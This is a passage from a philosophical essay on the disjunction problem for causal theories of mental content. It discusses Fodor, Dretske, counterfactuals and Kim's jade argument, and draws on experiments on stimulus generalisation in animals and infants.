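R is more probable given a dog (0.95) than given a dog-or-fox (200 out of 300, or 0.67). The probability for the disjunction is an average of the probabilities for dogs and foxes, so it can't be higher than both. The other condition compares R with the pupil's other representations. If she also has a representation for mammals, a dog is more probable given R than given the mammal representation. Usher never compares the probability of a dog given R with that of a dog-or-fox given R, so the disjunction has no automatic advantage.

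But his first condition can make contents too narrow. R is even more probable given a dog a few feet away at noon than given a dog, so the narrower category would seem to be a better candidate for its content. Rupert's 1999 theory makes the same comparison but considers only natural kinds, which excludes dogs at noon.

Artiga and Sebastián object that such theories still can't allow for some common mistakes. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, and predators avoid both. If both insects cause the predator's state equally often, bees don't meet Usher's first condition. If bees evolve to look less like droneflies, the state could even come to mean dronefly, which would make it a mystery why the predator refuses harmless food. The avoidance is less mysterious if the state means "bee or dronefly", since a predator might sensibly avoid anything that could well be a bee, but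 then avoiding a dronefly is never a mistake.

The pattern on the retina that comes between a dog and R is another candidate for R's content. Roche and Sober prove that if dogs affect R only through such a pattern, no formula in the table that can exclude dog-or-fox selects the dog over the pattern. The formula that selects whatever is most probable given R can favour the dog, for example if many different patterns lead from dogs to R and each is fairly improbable, but it can't exclude dog-or-fox. They also try 240 combinations of their basic formulas, and none solves both problems. One further formula solves both by comparing the squares of the probabilities, but they admit that it looks strange, and it fails if dogs and foxes both make R more probable, as one would expect of two causes.

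Some representations probably should have disjunctive contents, and theories like Usher's tend to exclude those too. Different mixtures of light can have exactly the same effect on the eye, and Artiga and Sebastián think that a brain state that responds to two such mixtures represents either one. But if one of them is even slightly more likely to cause the state, Usher's conditions rule out the other. Rupert allows a disjunctive content when two kinds cause a representation about equally often and much more often than anything else does. That gives a sensible result for jade, which is two minerals, but it also implies that if a predator can't tell bees from droneflies, its state means bee-or-dronefly. The probabilities could be the same in both cases, so they can't establish that a jade collector has one concept for two minerals while the predator is wrong about half of the insects it avoids.

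## What a causal law implies about a stimulus that was never presented

Fodor's argument against Dretske and the view that R means dog-or-fox both start from the claim that a fox at dusk would have caused an R during the lessons, although no fox came. The claim is probably true, but the law that dogs cause Rs doesn't make it true. That law supports conditionals about dogs, such as that another terrier would have caused an R if it had walked past during the lessons. It doesn't imply anything about what a fox, or anything else that isn't a dog, would have caused.

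### The law behind the fox

The conditional about the fox needs a further law. It could be a law about foxes at dusk, but a law about appearances explains more:

1. Anything that shows this learner a brownish shape with a tail causes an R.
2. Dogs show her that shape, so dogs cause Rs.
3. Foxes at dusk show her that shape too, so foxes at dusk cause Rs.

The dog law and the fox law both follow from the first line and facts about how the animals look, and neither follows from the other. This is also why people feel confident about the fox that never appeared. They know what a fox looks like in bad light, so they don't have to infer anything from the forty dogs.

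So a law about appearances does supply the conditional that Fodor wants, but it doesn't cover all and only dogs and foxes. It covers a brown coat on a fence with its belt hanging down, and it doesn't cover a fox close up at noon or a dog asleep under a blanket. Reading R's content off this law gives "thing with that shape", not dog-or-fox. To get dog-or-fox, Fodor has to use the two derived laws and ignore the one that explains them. *Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols* also finds a problem in this part of his theory, concerning which properties are causally operative when something produces a mental symbol.

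*A Modest Proposal*, by Maudlin, distinguishes two senses in which a law can support a counterfactual. In the first, people who accept that it is a law that all Fs are Gs will generally accept that a given thing would have been a G if it had been an F. In the second, the law is part of what makes the counterfactual true. Anyone who hears that the pupil took a fox for a dog can reasonably believe that she would have done the same a few weeks earlier, but a theory of content needs more than this reasonable belief. If her lessons gave R a content, they did so before anyone heard about the mistake, so the theory needs some fact about the pupil at the time of the lessons, for which the later mistake is evidence.

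Even the right law doesn't strictly imply anything about one particular fox, because laws about learners hold only if other things are equal. Putnam points out in *A Theory of Reference* that such laws don't settle individual cases. Other things being equal, sugar dissolves in hot coffee, but a particular lump may be abnormal, in which case it would not have dissolved. Similarly, the Thursday fox might have come while the pupil was tying her shoelace. This is a minor problem for Fodor, who needs to know only what effect a fox at dusk would typically have had.

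A more serious question is under which suppositions the fox law would still hold. Accidental generalizations also hold under some suppositions. If it had rained on the Thursday, the dogs would still have worn their collars. Lange (1999) argues that laws and accidents differ here in kind, not degree. But the laws about R depend on what the learner has been taught. The fox law would stop holding after a week of lessons about foxes, just as the dog law would not have existed without lessons about dogs. Both laws describe a learner in a certain state, so they apply to an imagined situation only if it leaves her in that state, and showing her a fox may change it.

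### The nearest worlds and three foxes

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account of counterfactuals. On this account, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in the nearest possible worlds where A happens, meaning those that differ least from the actual world. More exactly, some world with both A and B must be nearer than any world with A but not B.

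Putnam illustrates this with the lump of sugar. In some possible worlds, someone puts it in the coffee and it stays solid because the laws of physics are different. In others, the physics is the same as ours but the sugar stays solid by an improbable accident. It is still true that the sugar would have dissolved if someone had put it in the coffee, because these worlds are too far from the actual world. But adding a detail to the supposition can change which worlds are nearest, so it is false that the sugar would have dissolved if someone had wrapped it in foil and put it in the coffee.

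The supposition that a fox turned up in training also leaves out details, and they matter. Three cases need separating.

In the first, the fox comes after training. This happened in the story, so the nearest world is the actual one, and the fox causes an R. This alone implies nothing about the lessons.

In the second case, a fox wanders through the garden on the Thursday evening, and nobody corrects the pupil. The nearest such world matches the actual one until just before the fox comes through the hedge. The pupil has had the same lessons and has the same eyes, so the fox causes an R. She then goes on to her next lesson much as she would have anyway.

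In the third, the teacher includes foxes in the lessons, some of them at dusk, and says no whenever the pupil responds to a fox with an R. The first fox still causes an R, because the correction comes only after the R. After enough corrections, foxes stop causing Rs. Pavlov trained a dog in roughly this way, as *SSCC TD* recounts. Food followed a luminous circle but not a luminous square. At first the dog salivated at both shapes, but after enough training it salivated only at the circle.

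| Case | Does the first fox cause an R? | The pupil afterwards | Would a fox at dusk cause an R a month later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox met after training | Yes | As her lessons left her | Yes |
| Fox met in training, no correction | Yes | Much the same | Yes |
| Foxes shown in training and corrected | Yes | Able to tell foxes from dogs | No |

Fodor's argument depends on the second case because he says that training established a correlation between R and dog-or-fox. The pupil finishes training with a tendency to respond to both animals in the second case, but only to dogs in the third. Correction therefore matters, even though his premise that a fox would have caused an R in training is true in both cases.

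A defender of Dretske might therefore argue that the third case is the relevant one, since a fox that was part of the *lessons* would have come with a correction. But this doesn't help much, because the pupil in the third case has learned to exclude foxes, and the actual pupil makes the mistake because she never had that lesson. Striking a match lights it and leaves it unable to light again, but that doesn't show that the match wasn't flammable before it was struck. Likewise, lessons about foxes would have removed the pupil's tendency to respond to them, but that doesn't show that she lacked it.

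An example of Artiga's also counts against using a better-trained pupil. John lost part of his sight in a very unlikely childhood accident, so he can't tell oranges from tangerines and applies one concept to both. In the nearby worlds, he never had the accident and applies the concept only to oranges. If an orange also happened to be the first thing to cause his concept, Prinz's theory implies that the concept means orange. Artiga finds it more natural to say that it means something like orange or tangerine. The theory goes wrong because it relies on worlds where John has better eyesight, and replacing the real pupil with one who has had lessons about foxes is a similar substitution.

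Still, "if a fox had turned up in training" could mean either that the fox wandered in or that the teacher brought it, and R's content can't depend on which of these a philosopher had in mind. Fodor would do better to drop the conditional and talk about the pupil's actual state on the Thursday, regardless of what might have changed it afterwards.

### What else the pupil believes

Her state on the Thursday includes more than what she learned about dogs. Suppose on Friday a neighbour tells her that a fox has been after his hens. A fox at dusk that evening might not cause an R, because she is expecting a fox, and a brown terrier might not cause one either. By the following week she has forgotten the warning, and both animals would cause Rs again. These changes in what would cause an R have nothing to do with her lessons.

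On the nearest-worlds account, each conditional has a clear answer, because each holds fixed what she believed on that evening. But then the question of what would have caused an R during training has no single answer. Rupert (2000), in *Dispositions Indisposed*, raises a problem of this sort for Fodor, who had held atomism, the view that a representation gets its content independently of the contents of a person's other representations. Rupert argues that the pattern of what would cause a representation doesn't satisfactorily fix its content on its own. To have any chance of getting the right results, Fodor must also consider the contents of the person's other mental states at the time, which means giving up atomism. Rupert notes that Fodor later qualified his atomism, but thinks the problem remains, because what a person is disposed to think depends on her mental states taken together.

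Fodor could reply that the laws about R hold only when other things are equal, and that they are not equal after the neighbour's warning. But many beliefs could affect whether a fox causes an R, and the obvious way to identify the relevant ones is by what they are about. Boghossian found a similar difficulty in describing worlds without mistakes.

Rupert's objection gives Dretske no advantage over Fodor. On some evenings a fox would not have caused an R, but the same is true of a dog, so the pupil's beliefs can't be used to count dogs and leave out foxes. The actual-history view is better off, since the beliefs the pupil held when each dog appeared have already had their effect.

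### Whether two laws make one

Suppose it is a law that dogs cause Rs, and another law that foxes at dusk cause Rs. It follows logically that anything that is a dog or a fox at dusk causes an R, but it doesn't follow that this statement is itself a law. If it isn't, R may have no lawful connection with the property of being a dog or a fox at dusk, only one with dogs and another with foxes at dusk.

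The best-known argument that such a statement isn't a law is Kim's jade example, in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992). The generalisation that jade is green seems to support counterfactuals, because anything that was jade would be either jadeite or nephrite, and either would be green by law. But suppose the records show that the millions of green samples were all jadeite. The samples would then strongly support the claim that jadeite is green and give no support to the claim that nephrite is. We would no longer think that they confirmed the generalisation about jade, even though every sample was an instance of it.

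Kim takes this to show that the generalisation is not projectible, which means that observing some instances doesn't give the usual reason to expect the same of the next one. He adds a general argument, which goes like this for R:

1. Forty dogs have each caused an R, which supports the claim that dogs cause Rs.
2. Each of those dogs was also a dog-or-wombat. If instances can support disjunctive generalisations in the usual way, the forty dogs equally support the claim that dogs-or-wombats cause Rs.
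3. That claim implies that wombats cause Rs.
4. So observing forty dogs supports the claim that wombats cause Rs, which is absurd.

An obvious objection is that the argument would also rule out genuine laws. Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet "emeralds are green" is still a law. Kim replies that how we describe a property doesn't matter. African and non-African emeralds are alike in the ways that justify drawing conclusions about one from the other, whereas jadeite and nephrite have different structures. He allows that a disjunction of two properties may sometimes be a property too, but this doesn't follow merely from both disjuncts being properties.

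This is awkward for Fodor, because Kim finds the principle he is defending, that a disjunction of heterogeneous kinds is not itself a kind, in Fodor's own earlier work on the sciences. Fodor could answer that dogs and foxes aren't heterogeneous. They belong to the same family and look alike, so learning that dogs cause Rs does give some reason to expect that foxes at dusk will. That seems right, but the reason depends on their shared family or shape, so the law would be about that shared property. Dogs and electrodes share no such property. Kim's restriction is therefore good at ruling out the wilder candidates for what R is about, but it is less clear that it rules out foxes.

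Fodor can give a stronger answer, that he needs counterfactuals while Kim's test concerns evidence. Kim grants that "jade is green" seems to support counterfactuals. If a fox at dusk would have caused an R, it doesn't matter to Fodor whether a scientist who had observed only dogs would have been entitled to predict it. But Kim explains the failure of the evidence by a lack of similarity between the things themselves, and someone who thinks that properties consist in real similarities can still deny that being a dog-or-electrode is a property.

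Dretske can't use Kim's argument as it stands, because his condition goes from an R back to the animal, which puts the disjunction in the consequent rather than the antecedent. "Every R comes from a dog or a fox" is weaker than "every R comes from a dog", so whatever supports the second also supports the first, without giving us unearned evidence about foxes. To exclude disjunctive information, Dretske would have to add to his definition a requirement that information be about genuine properties.

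Several philosophers reject Kim's restriction altogether. Kim is mainly interested in pain, which different physical states might produce in humans, reptiles and Martians. He asks why pain should be fit for laws if a disjunction of those states isn't. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, denies that this argument threatens psychological kinds. Gozzano, in *Second Order Properties*, argues that accepting Kim's reasoning about heterogeneous properties would undermine most of what scientists do. But Kim's opponents don't all have good arguments against disjunctions. Jaworski, in *Multiple-Realizability, Explanation and the Disjunctive Move*, criticizes the usual reasons for thinking that psychology can't be reduced to disjunctions of physical types.

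The restriction against mixed kinds in laws could remove the law that the causal theory started with. R might be one pattern of neurons in the pupil and a quite different one in her brother, which would make R itself a mixed kind. There may then be no law that dogs cause Rs in people generally. A causal theorist can avoid this by stating a separate law for each learner, as the example of the pupil does.

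### If disjunctive properties are barred

Suppose the restriction holds and there is no law about dogs-or-foxes. The causal formula then gives R two separate contents, dog and fox-at-dusk, so R is ambiguous, like the word "bat". When the fox causes an R, the R is false on one meaning and true on the other. The formula gives no reason to choose between them, so the restriction makes the pupil's mistake no easier to explain.

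Fodor's principle of charity might provide a reason to say that R means "dog" rather than "fox". It gives R whatever content R correlates with best. Once the disjunction "dog or fox" is excluded, dogs should correlate with R much better than foxes do, since they have caused nearly all of the pupil's Rs. The R at dusk would then be false, which would be a gain for causal theories. But the brownish shape with a tail correlates with R better still, because it was present every time, whether a dog or a fox produced it, and a law about that shape isn't disjunctive in Kim's sense. So a causal theorist who bars disjunctions must still rule out the possibility that R refers to an appearance.

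The restriction would also cause a problem for real disjunctive concepts. A jade collector surely can think about jade. But if there are no laws about jade, a theory that derives content from laws can't account for this. It allows only that his representation has two meanings, jadeite and nephrite, which makes him seem confused in a way that most jade owners aren't.

There is another reason to be suspicious of adding laws together. Dogs cause Rs in the pupil, and they also cause tokenings of P, her representation for pets. These two laws have the same cause, whereas the laws about dogs and foxes have the same effect. If two laws with the same effect add up to one law with a disjunctive cause, then two laws with the same cause should add up to one law with a disjunctive effect, and "R-or-P" would mean dog. Mariano describes this as a second disjunction problem, and he thinks Fodor's theory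 solves neither. Nobody believes that R-or-P is the pupil's representation of dogs, so anyone who combines laws with the same effect needs a reason for not combining laws with the same cause.

Fodor needs content to be robust, meaning that a representation keeps its content when other things cause it. Antony and Levine (1990) pair this requirement with lawfulness in their title, *The nomic and the robust*. The question about Fido causes Rs lawfully, but R isn't about the question. So anyone who thinks content is robust already has to deny that every lawful cause of R contributes to what R means. That a fox would lawfully have caused an R in training is therefore not enough to show that R is partly about foxes. Fodor's argument works against Dretske only because Dretske lets the lawful connections of the training period fix content and has no further test for distinguishing among them.

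### Responses outside the training

Whether a stimulus that was never presented would have triggered a response is partly an empirical question, and psychologists have studied it since the 1950s. Shepard (1987) describes the method that Guttman and Kalish used with pigeons in 1956. They lit a translucent key with light of a single wavelength, such as 550 nanometres (a yellowish green), and rewarded only some of the bird's pecks with grain. A pigeon trained this way kept pecking long after the grain stopped, so the experimenters had time to show it many other wavelengths and measure how fast it pecked at each.

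The birds also pecked at colours they had never seen in training. Their pecking rates formed an orderly curve, which psychologists call a generalisation gradient. After training with a single rewarded stimulus, such a curve typically peaks at that stimulus and falls evenly on both sides, according to *Odour generalisation and detection dog training*.

The design resembles the case of the fox that nobody corrects. No colour brought grain during the test, so nothing taught the bird to treat the new ones differently. The results support Fodor's assumption that a learner will respond to some things outside her training. But Fodor treats the fox as something that either would or would not have caused an R, whereas pecking declines gradually as the colour changes, with no obvious cutoff. If a theorist includes every colour that gets any pecks in the content, the content will depend on how long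 the experimenter runs the test.

The trained stimulus doesn't always produce the strongest response. *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat* reports that rats trained to approach a panel of a certain length responded significantly more strongly to an untrained panel twice as long. That isn't a reason to conclude that the rat's inner state represents the long panel better than the trained one. In bees trained without an unrewarded stimulus for contrast, responses spread widely. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* found that they significantly preferred the trained stimulus to only one of the five others. Learning was weak in that experiment, which may explain some of the spread.

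When an animal learns that a stimulus brings no reward, its responses to other stimuli can change too. *When time matters* cites Hanson (1959) for one such effect, peak shift, which typically appears when an animal learns that one stimulus brings a reward and another on the same scale doesn't. *Stimulus generalization* describes an experiment by Stevenson (1966) in which 24 pigeons learned to tell a rewarded light of 550 nanometres from an unrewarded one of 574. Pigeons tested with colours around the rewarded one pecked most at 538 and 544 nanometres, rather than at 550. Others were tested with colours around the unrewarded one, and they pecked least at 586 rather than at 574.

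The usual explanation, which goes back to Kenneth Spence, is that training produces a tendency to respond and a tendency not to respond, and that both spread to neighbouring stimuli. The invented numbers below illustrate how this can move the peak.

| Wavelength (nm) | Tendency to peck | Tendency not to peck | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 538 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 544 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| 550 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
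| 556 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The tendency to peck is strongest at 550, but 550 is also nearer to the unrewarded colour than 544 is, so the bird pecks most at 544. On this explanation, unrewarded colours spaced evenly on both sides of 550 should cancel out and leave the peak at 550. *When time matters* mentions a study in which people trained this way showed no peak shift.

If the pupil learns at all like the pigeons, showing her a fox and correcting her response might change how she responds to dogs as well as foxes. A bulldog, which looks very little like a fox, might then get a stronger response than the spaniels she learned from. The corrected pupil would then differ from the actual one in more than her response to foxes, which is a further reason not to use the corrected pupil's responses to decide what the actual pupil means.

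*Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* explains that people can generalise by an abstract relation between stimuli as well as by similarity, and that peak shift emerges in conditions that hinder the use of rules. Someone who works out that the greener of two lights is the right choice may keep choosing the greener light well beyond the colours she learned with. The effect that an unpresented stimulus would have on her therefore depends on which rule she has in mind, much as Rupert's objection would lead one to expect.

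The experiments closest to the pupil's lessons use infants and pictures of animals. Infants tend to look longer at something new, so an experimenter can show them a series of cats, then a new cat next to an animal of another kind. If they look longer at the other animal, researchers usually conclude that they have formed a category that includes the new cat but not the other animal. *The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood* describes a study in which Quinn and Johnson did this with two-month-olds. After seeing only cats, the infants had no significant preference for a rabbit, an elephant or a dog over a new cat. Infants in another group, who had seen various mammals, did distinguish new mammals from furniture.

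If infants who have seen only cats show no preference for a dog, that is weak evidence for the kind of case Fodor has in mind. They may have grouped the dog with the cats, or they may have formed no category of cats at all. Even a clear preference is not the most direct evidence of a category, as *Speech Facilitates the Categorization of Motions in 9-Month-Old Infants* points out. A stricter test is whether infants treat a new cat like one they have already seen.

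New members of the right kind don't automatically trigger the learned response either. *Eleven-Month-Olds Link Sound Properties With Animal Categories* reports that infants who learn that an unfamiliar kind of animal makes a certain sound will extend the sound to new animals of that kind if they learned it from several examples, but not if they learned it from only one. So the conditional about a dog the pupil never met depends on how her lessons went, as does the conditional about the fox.

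None of these experiments establishes what the state behind the response means. When a pigeon trained at 550 nanometres pecks at 544, the state may mean exactly the trained colour, and the bird has made a mistake. The state may instead mean "greenish", and the bird is right. Or the bird may notice that the colour is different and peck anyway, because a wasted peck takes very little effort. The experimenter would record the same number of pecks in each case.
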